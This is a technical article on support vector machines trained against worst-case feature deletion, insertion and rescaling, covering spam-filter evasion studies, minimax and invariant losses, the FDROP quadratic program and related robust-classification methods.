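# Support vector machines trained against worst-case feature deletion, insertion and rescaling

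## Linear classifiers and attackers who edit their inputs

A support vector machine (SVM) learns from labeled examples to sort objects into two classes. A linear SVM gives a numerical weight to each measured property of an object, called a feature, and determines the class from the weighted sum. Like most supervised learning, this approach relies on the assumption that new objects will resemble the training examples. The assumption no longer holds when a spammer rewords a message to get past a filter or when some of a camera's pixels fail. Since 2006, researchers have prepared SVMs for both cases by training them on the most damaging version of each example that an attacker or a fault could produce within stated limits.

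### Scores, margins and the hinge loss

The simplest text classifiers ignore word order and represent a message as a bag of words. This is a vector x with one entry for each word in the vocabulary, where x_j is the number of times word j occurs in the message. The number of features, d, can reach hundreds of thousands in a working spam filter, but five are enough to show the mechanism.

A linear classifier consists of a weight vector w, with one weight per feature. The score of a message with feature vector x is w·x = w_1·x_1 + … + w_d·x_d. If the score is positive, the classifier predicts +1 (spam here), and otherwise −1 (legitimate). Suppose a filter with the weights below receives an advertisement for home loans.

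| Word | Weight | Count in the message | Weight × count |
|---|---|---|---|
| refinance | 1.0 | 2 | 2.0 |
| free | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| click | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 |
| meeting | −0.9 | 1 | −0.9 |
| draft | −1.0 | 0 | 0 |

The score is 1.8, so the filter blocks the message. Many classifiers also add a constant, called the bias, to the score, which moves the threshold away from zero. *LIBLINEAR* (Fan, Chang and colleagues, 2008), a widely used software library for linear classifiers, treats the bias as the weight of one extra feature that has the same value in every example, so the formulas can omit a separate term for it.

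Multiplying the score by the true label y gives the margin, y(w·x), which is positive when the prediction is right. Each feature's contribution to the margin is y·w_j·x_j. For the advertisement, where y = +1, the last column lists these contributions. In a legitimate message, y = −1, so the signs flip and one "meeting" contributes +0.9. A contribution depends on the count as well as the weight. For example, the weights of "refinance" and "draft" have the same magnitude, but "refinance" supplies most of what keeps the advertisement on the spam side.

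Training means choosing w from n labelled examples. An SVM measures its error on each of them with the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − margin). The loss is zero once the margin reaches 1 and grows in a straight line below that, so a correct prediction with a margin of 0.2 still costs 0.8. A wrong prediction always costs at least 1, which makes the summed hinge loss an upper bound on the number of training mistakes. The SVM objective adds a penalty on large weights:

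minimise over w:  ½‖w‖² + C · Σ_i max(0, 1 − y_i(w·x_i))

Here ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights, the sum runs over the n training examples, and the positive constant C sets how strongly the hinge loss counts relative to the penalty. The problem is convex, so every local minimum is also a global minimum.

### Three ways to edit a message

An attacker can interfere with such a classifier during training, which NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls poisoning, or after deployment, which it calls evasion. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues poisoned the SpamBayes filter by sending it spam that contained an entire English dictionary. Because these messages entered the training data labelled as spam, they raised the spam scores of ordinary words. About 100 of them among 10,000 training messages made the filter block so much legitimate mail that it was no longer worth using.

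In an evasion attack, the attacker alters only the input and leaves the training data and the classifier's weights unchanged. Against a bag-of-words filter, this means changing word counts. Everything that follows concerns evasion.

A spammer can delete a telltale word by leaving it out or misspelling it so that the filter no longer recognises it. Without "refinance", the advertisement scores −0.2 and reaches the inbox. In insertion, the spammer adds innocent words that the message did not contain. Two copies of "draft" lower the original score by 2.0, again to −0.2. In rescaling, the spammer keeps the same words but uses some more often and others less often. One "refinance" instead of two, together with a second "meeting", brings the score to −0.1.

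Whether rescaling helps an attacker depends on how the filter counts words. Virus Bulletin's *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack* (2006) contrasts SpamBayes and DSPAM, which register only whether a word occurs in a message, with POPFile, which counts every repetition. The article shows how a spammer can exploit POPFile's counting to get mail past it.

The same changes occur without an attacker. *Nightmare at Test Time* (Globerson and Roweis, 2006) gives the example of "hurricane", a word that can be a very reliable sign of spam in one season's training data and be missing from the next season's spam. The paper also considers a face-recognition camera whose pixels fail one after another. In medicine, a patient may not have had some of the tests that a diagnostic classifier uses. All of these amount to deletion if the classifier records missing values as zero. *Learning to classify with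 missing and corrupted features* (Dekel, Shamir and Xiao, 2009) studies features that are present in training but deleted or corrupted at classification time. Such differences between training and test data are examples of dataset shift, the subject of *Dataset Shift*, a collection edited by Quiñonero Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues (2008).

An accidental fault, such as a dead pixel, can damage examples of either class, whereas an attacker alters examples of only one class, as a spammer edits only spam.

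### From an arms race to a game

Researchers first treated evasion as a mathematical problem in spam filtering. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a survey of attacks on machine learning, date the field to *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004). Until then, engineers had repaired their filters by hand after each new trick. Dalvi and colleagues instead described a game between a filter and a spammer, in which the spammer loses something with each change to a message and gains something with each spam message that gets through.

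Their filter was naive Bayes, which is also linear. Each word's weight is the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency in spam to its frequency in legitimate mail. The spammer knows these weights and looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that pushes a message below the threshold. If that cost exceeds the reward, the spammer sends the original. The filter then adjusts once to this strategy. When a message arrives, the filter adds up the probabilities of all the spam messages that the spammer would have turned into that exact message, and uses the total in place of the ordinary spam probability.

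On a set of 481 spam and 2,412 legitimate messages, naive Bayes missed 94 spam messages when they were unaltered. When the spammer could add up to 20 words to each, naive Bayes missed all 481, while the filter adjusted for the spammer's changes missed 93. Synonym replacement was harder to counter, and the adjusted filter missed 164 spam messages, compared with 408 for naive Bayes.

These results depend on strong assumptions. Each side knows the other's costs and rewards. The spammer also knows the filter's weights but believes that the filter is the ordinary one, and the filter is designed for a spammer who plays the best response to that belief. When Dalvi and colleagues let the two sides keep responding to each other, the word-adding game never reached a stable state. Spammers overused innocent words until those words became signs of spam, then dropped them, after which the words looked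 innocent again.

In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek called the assumptions unrealistic and asked how much an attacker could do with less knowledge. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. The maximum entropy filter, better known as logistic regression, resembles an SVM in that training fits the boundary between the classes directly. They then counted how many words an attacker would need to insert to get half of the blocked spam through.

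Adding random dictionary words to a spam message did not help, and on average made it look more like spam. Words that are common in ordinary English but rare in spam worked much better. With the best word list for each filter, 112 words were enough against naive Bayes and 149 against maximum entropy, without sending any test messages. An attacker who could send test messages and see which ones the filter blocked needed only 29 words against naive Bayes and 9 against maximum entropy, though finding them took more than 60,000 queries. A quicker search with a few thousand queries gave 59 and 20. A companion paper, Lowd and Meek's *Adversarial Learning*, gives efficient algorithms for learning enough about a linear classifier to attack it, so keeping the weights secret offers limited protection.

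Lowd and Meek found only one effective remedy, frequent retraining. After they added attacked messages to the training data, both filters blocked nearly as much spam as before the attack, or slightly more. But retraining works only if the defender collects and labels new spam faster than spammers find new words. Lowd and Meek say they hope defenders can do this.

### Why an ordinary SVM is fragile

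Before the attack, the maximum entropy filter was more accurate than naive Bayes, letting through 31% less spam at the same rate of false alarms. But it was easier to beat for an attacker who could query it, because it gave some words large weights. Adding the single word it most strongly associated with legitimate mail could move a typical blocked message 63% of the way to being accepted, compared with 13% for the strongest such word in naive Bayes. Lowd and Meek did not test an SVM, but an SVM can acquire large weights in the same way.

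The SVM objective only partly discourages a classifier from relying on a few heavily weighted features. Its penalty on squared weights favors many small weights over a few large ones. If two words always occur together, once each, in spam and never elsewhere, giving each a weight of ½ achieves a margin of 1 with the smallest penalty. But the objective trades this penalty off against the hinge loss, which depends only on the total margin. A margin of 1 that comes from one word gives the same hinge loss as a margin of 1 spread over ten.

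The five-word filter can be compared with a second one that gives the first three words weight 0.6 and the last two −0.6. The second filter also gives the advertisement a score of 1.8, and it still blocks the message, with a score of 0.6, after the spammer deletes "refinance". Its penalty, ½‖w‖², is also lower, at 0.9 instead of 1.53. Suppose the training data contain the advertisement and one legitimate newsletter in which "free", "click" and "meeting" each appear once. The first filter passes the newsletter with a score of −0.2 and a hinge loss of 0.8, while the second blocks it and has a loss of 1.6. With C = 1, the objective is 2.33 for the first filter and 2.5 for the second, so SVM training selects the first of the two, although it is more fragile.

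The newsletter has exactly the same counts as the advertisement without "refinance", so no filter that uses only these five words can label both correctly. At least in this small case, a filter that catches the edited advertisement must mislabel the newsletter. Ordinary training does not reward that trade-off because the edited advertisement is not in the data.

Globerson and Roweis produced the same weakness in a controlled test. They generated examples with 20 features and labeled them with a rule that gave the first feature a weight of 5 and each of the others a weight of −2. An SVM trained on intact data made more errors as they raised the probability of deleting the first feature from the test examples. They criticized the usual penalty as generic because it discourages all large weights without regard to which features a particular example depends on. Lowd and Meek's results are consistent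 with this. When they shrank the weights of the maximum entropy filter with a stronger penalty, attackers needed 60% to 100% more words, but the filter was still easier to beat than naive Bayes. Lowd and Meek expected further shrinking to reduce accuracy on ordinary mail.

### Training against the worst permitted edit

The alternative is to put the edits into the training objective. Minimax training chooses the weights that give the lowest objective when an opponent, who knows those weights, replaces every training example by its most damaging permitted version:

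minimise over w:  ½‖w‖² + C · Σ_i max over x′ in P(x_i) of max(0, 1 − y_i(w·x′))

The perturbation set P(x_i) contains every version of example i that the attacker could produce, including the unaltered one. The search for the worst x′ in this set is the inner maximisation. If P(x_i) consists of the copies of x_i with up to K features set to zero, the resulting classifier is FDROP, the deletion-resistant SVM of Globerson and Roweis.

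The formula does not require the attacker's costs and rewards, which Dalvi and colleagues needed, or the probability that a given pixel will fail. Globerson and Roweis chose the worst case because a designer rarely knows in advance how features will disappear. Kantarcioglu and Xi, in *Adversarial Data Mining*, object that minimax solutions are too pessimistic because they leave out what the attacker wants. A spammer who removes every selling word from an advertisement evades the filter, but the message no longer advertises anything. Minimax training can account for such limits only through the perturbation set, so a designer who sets K too high will lose accuracy by protecting against edits that no spammer would make.

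## How an invariance becomes a convex worst-case loss

Many changes to an object, such as deleting a word, can leave its label unchanged. A handwritten 3 is still a 3 after it moves one pixel to the left, and a message that offers "V1agra" sells the same product as one that offers "Viagra". Machine-learning researchers call such a change an invariance. *Convex Learning with Invariances* (Teo, Globerson and colleagues, 2007) introduced a training loss that works for any set of invariances, provided that a program can find the most damaging one for a given example and weights.

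### The general loss

The loss applies to any number of classes. The classifier computes a score f(x, y) for each possible label y and predicts the label with the highest score. For an example x whose true label is y, the loss is

ℓ(x, y, w) = sup over y′ and s in S of  Γ(y, y′)·[f(s(x), y′) − f(s(x), y)] + Δ(y, y′, s)

The supremum (sup) is the largest value that the expression reaches or approaches. S is the set of permitted transformations, and the transformed inputs s(x) make up the perturbation set P(x). The label y′ runs over all labels, including the right one. The square bracket is the score of y′ minus the score of the true label, both on the transformed input. Δ is the penalty for predicting y′ when the truth is y, and is normally zero when the two agree. Γ is a nonnegative scaling factor that sets how much the score difference counts relative to Δ. The opponent therefore looks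 for the transformation and wrong label that together give the largest loss.

With two classes, the formula reduces to a familiar one. Let f(x, y) = ½·y(w·x). On the transformed input, the score of the wrong label −y minus the score of the right label y is then −y(w·s(x)), which is the margin with its sign reversed. Set Γ to 1, and let Δ be 1 for a wrong label and 0 for the right one. The choice y′ = y contributes 0 and the choice y′ = −y contributes 1 − y(w·s(x)), so the loss becomes

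ℓ(x, y, w) = max over s in S of max(0, 1 − y(w·s(x)))

This is the worst-case hinge loss in the minimax objective. Under the original five-word filter, the home-loan advertisement has an ordinary hinge loss of 0. If the spammer may delete one word, its worst-case loss is 1.2, because deleting "refinance" lowers the margin to −0.2.

### Convexity and the bound on errors

The problem remains convex in w, although putting a maximisation inside a minimisation can make a problem very hard to solve. For a fixed transformation s and label y′, the expression inside the supremum is a linear function of w plus a constant, because the scores are linear in w. At any point between two weight vectors u and v, its value is therefore a weighted average of its values at u and v. Its value at u is at most the loss at u, and likewise at v, because the loss is the largest value over all pairs (s, y′). The value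 at the point between them is therefore at most the same weighted average of the two losses. This holds for every pair, including the worst one, so the loss at that point is also at most this average, which is what convexity requires.

The proof assumes nothing about S, so the transformations can be finite or infinite in number and need not follow any convenient formula. The scores must be linear in the weights, but not necessarily in the input. Ma, Ganapathiraman and colleagues (2020) point out in *Convex Representation Learning for Generalized Invariance in Semi-Inner-Product Space* that convex training lets the designer attribute a classifier's bad performance to the model rather than to a poor local minimum.

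Teo and colleagues also proved that the loss is an upper bound on the cost of the worst error an attacker can cause. Let s* be the transformation that leads to the prediction with the highest cost, let y* be the label the classifier predicts for s*(x), and let Δ(y, y*, s*) be that cost. The classifier predicts y* only if its score is at least as high as the true label's, so the term in square brackets is at least zero for the pair (y*, s*). Γ is never negative, so the expression is at least Δ(y, y*, s*) for this pair. The loss is the supremum of the expression over all pairs, so it is also at least Δ(y, y*, s*).

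In the two-class case, this means a training example with a worst-case loss below 1 is classified correctly under every permitted change. The sum of the losses is also at least as large as the number of training examples that an attacker could get misclassified. This bound can be loose, because an edit that drives a margin down to −9 gives a loss of 10 but causes only one error. A few such examples can dominate training.

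### Edits that change the label

This assumes that the permitted changes preserve the label. Most invariances hold only near the original input. A 6 is still a 6 after a slight rotation, but it becomes a 9 if rotated far enough. Replacing the first letter of "Viagra" and adding another at the end can produce "diagram". Some invariances also hold only for certain labels. Teo and colleagues give the example of mirror images, which preserve a 0 or an 8 but not a 2. The set S can therefore depend on both the example and its label.

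If a designer chooses the perturbation sets badly, the sets of two training examples with opposite labels may both contain some input z. One example then has a loss of at least 1 − w·z and the other a loss of at least 1 + w·z, so their losses sum to at least 2, whatever the weights.

The advertisement and the newsletter are such a pair, since deleting "refinance" makes them identical. Ordinary training can separate them with a weight of 1 for "refinance" and −⅓ for each of "free", "click" and "meeting", which gives both messages a margin of 1 and, with C = 1, an objective of 0.67. If the spammer may delete one word, however, no weights can bring the sum of the two losses below 2. Setting every weight to zero reaches 2 and incurs no penalty, so minimax training on these two messages returns a filter that ignores its input. This effect is weaker in larger training sets, but every such conflict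 still pushes the weights towards zero.

Teo and colleagues let Δ depend on the transformation so that a designer can reduce the loss for mistakes on extreme transformations. For example, the designer can choose a smaller Δ for severe over-exposure, which makes photographs almost impossible to label. In the two-class case, if Δ is 0.2 instead of 1 for some transformation, the classifier needs a margin of only 0.2 on the transformed input to avoid a loss. The transformation can still produce a large loss, because Γ does not depend on s. If the transformed input has a margin of −3, the loss falls only from 4 to 3.2.

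### One attack per example or one for all

In the minimax objective, the learner first fixes w, and the attacker then changes each example separately. Globerson, Teo, Smola and Roweis describe this as a zero-sum game, in which the attacker gains whatever the learner loses, in their chapter of *Dataset Shift* (edited by Quiñonero Candela and colleagues). They concede that real spammers may not know the details of a filter, which would make them weaker than the attacker in the model. But training against the stronger attacker prepares the classifier for any strategy within the same limits.

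Choosing the worst case separately for each example also simplifies the computation. The largest total loss is then the sum of the largest losses on the individual examples, so a program can solve n small problems one at a time.

But many of the faults that motivated this work affect all examples alike. A dead pixel is missing from every photograph the camera takes, and "hurricane" disappears from a whole season's spam. Globerson and Roweis therefore also considered uniform deletion, in which the attacker chooses one set of K features and removes it from every example. If one spam message depends on the word "refinance" and another on "casino", then with K = 1 an attacker who treats each message separately removes both words, while a uniform attacker must choose one. Uniform deletion is the less pessimistic assumption, since an attacker who treats each message separately could always make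 the same deletion everywhere.

Training against uniform deletion is still convex in w, because the objective for any fixed set of deleted features is an ordinary convex SVM objective, and the maximum of convex functions is convex. The inner maximisation is the difficult part. Deleting a feature lowers the margins of some examples and raises those of others, and the hinge loss stays at zero as long as the margin is above 1. The harm from deleting two features together is therefore not the sum of the harm from deleting each, so an attacker cannot find the worst set by ranking the features. Globerson and Roweis saw no efficient method and suggested only trying every set of K features when there are few enough sets. Their experiments often called for a K of around 10, which gives about 2 × 10²² sets for an image of 28 × 28 pixels. Training against separate deletions is feasible and also covers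 the uniform attack, but it loses more accuracy than is necessary for a case such as a camera with a few dead pixels.

Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, also considered separate worst-case changes to every example too conservative, and they limited the attacker in another way. Their attacker can shift each example in any direction, but the lengths of all the shifts together may not exceed a total c. Suppose that no linear classifier gets all the training examples right. Whatever the weights, at least one example then has a negative margin, and the attacker can do no better than to spend the whole allowance on it. This raises the total hinge loss by c‖w‖, so the minimax problem becomes

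minimise over w:  c‖w‖ + Σ_i max(0, 1 − y_i(w·x_i))

Apart from the missing square on ‖w‖, this is the ordinary SVM, and a suitable choice of C makes the two equivalent. The usual penalty on large weights therefore defends against a worst-case attacker who can move the examples by a limited total amount, equally easily in all directions. This result also makes Globerson and Roweis's complaint about generic penalties more precise. The theorem requires the same symmetric set of shifts for every example, but a spammer can delete only words that a message contains, so the theorem does not cover deletion.

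### Virtual examples and the MNIST experiment

Before 2007, a common way to make an SVM invariant to a transformation was to add transformed copies of the training examples, called virtual examples. This enlarges the training set and slows training. Burges and Schölkopf, in *Improving the Accuracy and Speed of Support Vector Machines*, avoided much of this extra computation by transforming only the support vectors, the training examples with a margin of 1 or less, which alone determine the solution.

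Burges and Schölkopf trained an SVM on the 60,000 handwritten digits in MNIST, shifted its support vectors by one pixel in each of four directions, and trained a second SVM on the shifted copies. The error rate on 10,000 test digits fell from 1.4% to 1.0%. The second SVM had roughly twice as many support vectors, which made it about half as fast at classification. Chapelle and Schölkopf (2001), in *Incorporating Invariances in Non-Linear Support Vector Machines*, later did better on a digit recognition task by building the invariances into the kernel, the function a non-linear SVM uses to compare two examples.

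Teo and colleagues objected that it is unclear what objective the virtual support vector method minimises. They regarded such methods as rough approximations to training on their own invariant loss. An SVM trained on every virtual example does have a clear objective, but it sums the hinge losses of all copies of each example, whereas the invariant loss counts only the worst one.

Their MNIST experiment compared these two approaches with a plain SVM. The 20 transformations were shifts of one or two pixels, rotations by 10 degrees either way, slight enlargement and shrinking, and slight shearing. The training sets were small, with 10 to 50 samples per digit, because invariances help most when data are scarce. At 50 samples per digit, the plain SVM trained on 500 images and the SVM with all virtual examples trained on 10,500. Invar-SVM, trained on the invariant loss, started from the same 500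 images and used transformed versions only where they were the worst case.

Both methods that used the transformations made significantly fewer errors than the plain SVM. Invar-SVM needed about half as many support vectors as the SVM trained on all virtual examples, but more than the plain SVM. The experiment shows that invariances can make up for a shortage of training data. It does not measure resistance to an attacker, because the test images were standard MNIST digits that nobody had altered to cause mistakes. Teo and colleagues came closer to measuring such resistance in a spam-filtering experiment with FSCALE, in which the attacker multiplies word counts by bounded factors.

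### Ellipsoids, curves and intervals

With 20 transformations, a program can find the worst one by trying them all. Several earlier methods handled infinite sets of perturbations, each relying on a set shape for which the worst case can be derived mathematically.

Bhattacharyya, Pannagadatta and Smola, in *A Second order Cone Programming Formulation for Classifying Missing Data*, started from examples with missing values. They replaced each such example by a normal distribution with mean x̄ and covariance matrix M, which describes how uncertain the estimated values are. They then required the classifier to be right with at least a chosen probability κ. This is the same as requiring it to be right on a whole ellipsoid around x̄, whose size γ grows with κ. The smallest margin in the ellipsoid is

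y(w·x̄) − γ·√(w·Mw)

The square root turns training into a second-order cone program, a type of convex problem in which a linear function bounds the length of a vector. When κ is 0.5, γ is zero and the problem is an ordinary SVM. When κ is below 0.5, γ is negative and the problem is no longer convex. The researchers tested the method on three public datasets after deleting half the values in some examples. Its worst-case error was slightly lower than that of an SVM that filled in the estimated values when half the examples were incomplete, and clearly lower when 90% were. Ma and colleagues say this kind of program takes a lot of computation to solve. Teo and colleagues noted that their approach could minimise an equivalent loss without the cone constraints.

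Rotation produces a curve instead of an ellipsoid, because an image's pixel values trace a path through the space of possible images as the angle θ changes. Graepel and Herbrich, in *Invariant Pattern Recognition by Semidefinite Programming Machines*, approximated this path by a polynomial in θ and required a margin of at least 1 along all of it. If the approximation is quadratic, the margin minus 1 has the form a + bθ + cθ², where a, b and c are linear in the weights w. This expression is nonnegative for every θ exactly when a and c are nonnegative and b² ≤ 4ac, so this condition replaces the infinitely many margin constraints, one for each angle. For polynomials of higher degree, the corresponding condition is that a certain matrix has no negative eigenvalues, which makes training a semidefinite program.

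Graepel and Herbrich also showed how to restrict θ to a segment, which is necessary to keep a 6 from turning into a 9. They tested their classifier on rotated digits, with only 20 training images for each pair of digits it had to distinguish. It made fewer errors than an ordinary SVM and slightly fewer than one with virtual support vectors. Their classifier's solution can depend on angles absent from the training data, whereas virtual examples have to be created in advance. But the exact method handles only one kind of transformation at a time, and semidefinite programs are hard to solve for large datasets. Teo and colleagues expected their approach to be considerably faster but did not compare the two methods' running times.

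The simplest infinite set is a box, in which each feature can take any value within r_j of its recorded value x_j. The attacker moves every feature to whichever end of its interval lowers the margin, so the worst margin is

y(w·x) − Σ_j r_j·|w_j|

Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggested handling interval bounds by checking only the corners of the set, which is enough because the margin is linear in x. A box with d features has 2^d corners, so the formula avoids a lot of computation. *Classification problems with imprecise data through separating hyperplanes* (2007) examines SVMs for interval data in detail and finds them useful for missing values too. *Ensemble Methods for Robust Support Vector Machines using Integer Programming* (2022) uses the more general rule for shifts of bounded length. If r is the greatest permitted length, the margin falls by at most r times the dual norm of w, which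 measures the size of w in a way that depends on how the designer measures the shifts. The paper describes choosing r as one of the main difficulties, and suggests testing several values of r against attacks of many sizes and keeping the one with the best average accuracy.

### The same objective in neural networks

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Madry et al., 2017) applies the minimax objective to neural networks. Its framework includes an earlier attack, the fast gradient sign method, which changes every feature by a fixed amount ε in the direction that increases the loss. Against a linear SVM, this single step finds the worst point of a box with r_j = ε, because the harmful direction for each feature depends only on the label and the sign of the feature's weight. In a neural network, the harmful direction can change as the input moves. The stronger attack,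 projected gradient descent, therefore takes many smaller steps and returns the input to the permitted set whenever a step leaves it, but it may still miss the most damaging change. Neither of the proofs by Teo and colleagues applies to this training. The network's scores are not linear in its weights, so the objective is generally not convex, and the loss at the change the search finds is no longer an upper bound on the penalty for the worst error.

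## Deleting up to K features

For a linear classifier and an attacker who deletes features, the inner maximisation has an exact solution that takes very little computation. Globerson and Roweis used this to write the training of FDROP as a quadratic program, which has a quadratic objective and linear constraints. Standard software can find its global minimum.

### The most damaging deletion

The margin of an example is the sum of its features' contributions, c_j = y·w_j·x_j. Setting x_j to zero takes c_j out of this sum and leaves the other contributions as they were, so deleting several features lowers the margin by the sum of their contributions. For fixed weights, the attacker therefore does best by deleting the K features with the largest contributions. If s is the sum of these K contributions, the margin falls to y(w·x) − s, and the worst-case hinge loss is

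max(0, 1 − y(w·x) + s)

Two classifiers can have the same margin on an intact example but very different values of s. Let x = (1, 1, 1, 1) and y = +1, so each feature's contribution equals its weight.

| Weights | Intact margin | Worst margin, one deletion | Worst margin, two deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, −1, 0.5) | 2.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| (0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.4) | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.1 |

Both classifiers have an ordinary hinge loss of zero. The attacker deletes the first classifier's feature that contributes 2 and then the one that contributes 1. Deleting the third feature, which contributes −1, would help the classifier. With K = 2, the worst-case loss is 1.5 for the first classifier and still zero for the second.

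The penalty ½‖w‖² is also lower for the second classifier, but in the ordinary objective, a margin above 1 does not reduce the loss any further. With this example as the only training data and C = 1, an ordinary SVM gives every feature a weight of ¼. The margin is then exactly 1 before deletion, so deleting any feature causes a loss. FDROP gives every feature a weight of ⅓ if K = 1 and ½ if K = 2, which keeps the margin at 1 after K features are deleted. The penalty rises from 0.125 to 0.22 for K = 1 and 0.5 for K = 2. The ordinary SVM already spreads its weights evenly here, so the protection comes entirely from making them larger.

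### From a choice of features to a linear program

The ranking of the contributions changes as the weights change during training, so a solver needs an expression for s that holds for all weights. One option is to define s as the largest sum of any K contributions, but this requires a separate constraint for every set of K features in every example. Globerson and Roweis derived a compact expression in two steps.

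The first step is to relax the attacker's choice. Let a_j be 1 if the attacker deletes feature j and 0 otherwise. Then

s = max over a of Σ_j a_j·c_j,  where each a_j is 0 or 1 and Σ_j a_j = K

The relaxed problem lets each a_j take any value between 0 and 1, as if the attacker could delete 40% of a feature. This makes it a linear program, in which both the objective and the constraints are linear. Allowing fractions does not raise the maximum. If the attacker deletes a fraction of one feature, they must also delete a fraction of at least one other, since K is a whole number. The attacker can then delete more of whichever contributes more and equally less of the other, until one of the two fractions reaches 0 or 1. This keeps the total at K and cannot lower the sum. Repeating the exchange removes all the fractions, so some all-or-nothing deletion is at least as damaging as any partial one.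 Globerson and Roweis argue this geometrically, using the fact that a linear function reaches its maximum at a corner of the permitted region. At every corner of this region, all the a_j are 0 or 1.

The relaxed problem still cannot go directly into the training objective. Training minimises over w while the attacker maximises over a, and a solver that minimised over both would pick the least harmful deletions. The second step removes this conflict with linear programming duality. Every linear program that maximises has a dual, a linear program that minimises, and the two have the same optimal value whenever an optimum exists. The dual of the attacker's problem is

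s = min over z and v of K·z + Σ_j v_j,  where z + v_j ≥ c_j and v_j ≥ 0 for every j

A short argument confirms this without the general theorem. For any z and v that satisfy the constraints, each deleted feature contributes at most z + v_j, so K of them contribute at most K·z + Σ_j v_j, which is therefore at least s. It equals s when z is the K-th largest contribution and each v_j is the amount by which c_j exceeds z, or zero if it does not. So z acts as a cut-off between the features that the attacker deletes and those that remain.

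For the weights (2, 1, −1, 0.5) and K = 1, setting the cut-off z to 2 and every v_j to zero gives a value of 2, the largest contribution. Setting z = 1 and v_1 = 1 also gives 2, and any cut-off between 1 and 2 can give the same value. A cut-off of 0.5 requires v_1 = 1.5 and v_2 = 0.5, for a total of 2.5, and a cut-off of 3 gives 3. The minimum is 2, which leaves a margin of 0.5, as in the table. For K = 2, z = 1 and v_1 = 1 give 2·1 + 1 = 3, and the margin is −0.5.

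The same substitution works wherever a problem involves the sum of the largest entries of a vector. Skaf (2005) used it in a code example for Boyd and Vandenberghe's textbook *Convex Optimization*. The example limits the combined share of the two largest holdings in a portfolio of 25 assets. The solver returned the same portfolio with the original constraint and with its linear replacement.

A closely related result comes from robust optimisation, the study of optimisation problems whose data are uncertain within known limits. *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization* (Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis, 2010) describes a model by Bertsimas and Sim in which only a limited number of the coefficients in each linear constraint may deviate from their expected values. As with feature deletion, the relaxation is exact and the dual is the budget times z plus a sum of excesses. Coefficients in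 that model can move in either direction, so changing any coefficient that affects the constraint can do harm, whereas deleting a feature sets it to zero and does harm only if the feature's contribution is positive.

### The complete training problem

With the dual in place of s, the attacker's problem is a minimisation like the learner's, and a solver can carry out both at once. FDROP becomes

minimise over w, ξ, z and v:  ½‖w‖² + C · Σ_i ξ_i

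subject to, for every example i and feature j:

- ξ_i ≥ 1 − y_i(w·x_i) + K·z_i + Σ_j v_ij
- ξ_i ≥ 0
- z_i + v_ij ≥ y_i·w_j·x_ij
- v_ij ≥ 0

Here ξ_i is the worst-case hinge loss of example i. Making z_i and v_ij larger than necessary never lowers ξ_i, so the minimum equals that of the original minimax problem. The constraints no longer contain products of a_j and w_j, and all of them are linear in the unknowns. If the classifier has a bias, Globerson and Roweis do not let the attacker delete its constant feature, and they leave its weight out of the penalty.

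The compact form is still much larger than an ordinary SVM because it has one variable v_ij for each feature of each example. With 100 training images of 784 pixels, FDROP has 79,384 variables, whereas an ordinary SVM has 884. Globerson and Roweis considered the program feasible for about a thousand examples and a thousand features, because each constraint involves few of the variables. In a chapter of the collection edited by Quiñonero Candela and colleagues, Globerson, Teo, Smola and Roweis note that a standard interior-point solver's memory use grows with the square of n·d and its running time with the cube. For a larger spam dataset they used a bundle method, which works with w directly and avoids the extra variables.

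Although Globerson and Roweis describe K as a maximum, their formulas require exactly K deletions. The two versions agree if at least K features of an example have contributions of zero or more, because the attacker can then make all K deletions without any of them raising the margin. Bag-of-words examples almost always meet this condition, since most of the vocabulary is absent from any one message and deleting an absent word changes nothing.

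Requiring exactly K deletions and allowing at most K can give different results when most features are present and K is large. In the four-feature example with weights (2, 1, −1, 0.5), deleting all four features leaves a margin of 0. An attacker who can delete fewer removes only the three features with positive contributions, which leaves a margin of −1. Forced deletions can even raise the margin, but only for an example that the classifier already gets wrong. The loss is then smaller than the ordinary hinge loss. Adding the constraint z_i ≥ 0 to the quadratic program gives the version with at most K deletions.

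### Weights built from partly deleted examples

The weight vector of an ordinary SVM is a weighted sum of training examples, Σ_i α_i·y_i·x_i. Each α_i lies between 0 and C, and it is zero for any example with a margin above 1. Globerson and Roweis derived the corresponding formula for FDROP by attaching a multiplier to each constraint of the quadratic program and setting the derivatives to zero:

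w_j = Σ_i α_i·y_i·x_ij·(1 − λ_ij)

The new quantity λ_ij is the share of feature j that the attacker deletes from example i. It lies between 0 and 1, and the shares for each example add up to K. The formula resembles that of an ordinary SVM trained on examples whose most useful features the attacker has already deleted. An example that keeps a margin above 1 after the worst deletion has α_i = 0, so it has no influence on the weights.

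The shares can be fractions when several features tie for deletion, even though the most damaging attack on any single example deletes each feature entirely or not at all. In the four-feature example with K = 1, FDROP gives every feature a weight of ⅓, so deleting any one of them does equal harm. The solution assigns each feature a share of ¼ and sets α to 4/9, so each weight is 4/9 × 3/4 = ⅓. If the K largest contributions are strictly larger than the rest, their shares are 1 and the others are 0.

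The ordinary SVM's dual depends on the training examples only through their dot products, so a kernel can replace those products. The FDROP dual contains dot products between partly deleted examples, so kernels do not carry over directly.

### Why feature selection is harder

In feature selection, the learner looks for a small set of features that classifies well on its own, whereas the attacker in FDROP looks for the set whose removal does the most damage. Feature selection is much harder because the learner chooses the features as well as the weights. Its objective at each w is the smallest loss over all sets of K features. Globerson and Roweis point out that the minimum of several convex functions is generally not convex, but the maximum, which FDROP uses, always is.

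An example with two features shows the difference between feature selection and worst-case deletion. Let x = (1, 1), y = +1 and K = 1. If the learner keeps the better feature, the hinge loss is the smaller of max(0, 1 − w_1) and max(0, 1 − w_2). This loss is not convex, because it is 0 at w = (1, 0) and w = (0, 1) but ½ at their midpoint (½, ½), and a convex function cannot rise between two points where it has the same value. If an attacker deletes the better feature, the loss is the larger of the two expressions. It is 1 at both endpoints and ½ at the midpoint, which is consistent with convexity. The example also shows that feature selection favours concentrated weights, while deletion favours spreading them.

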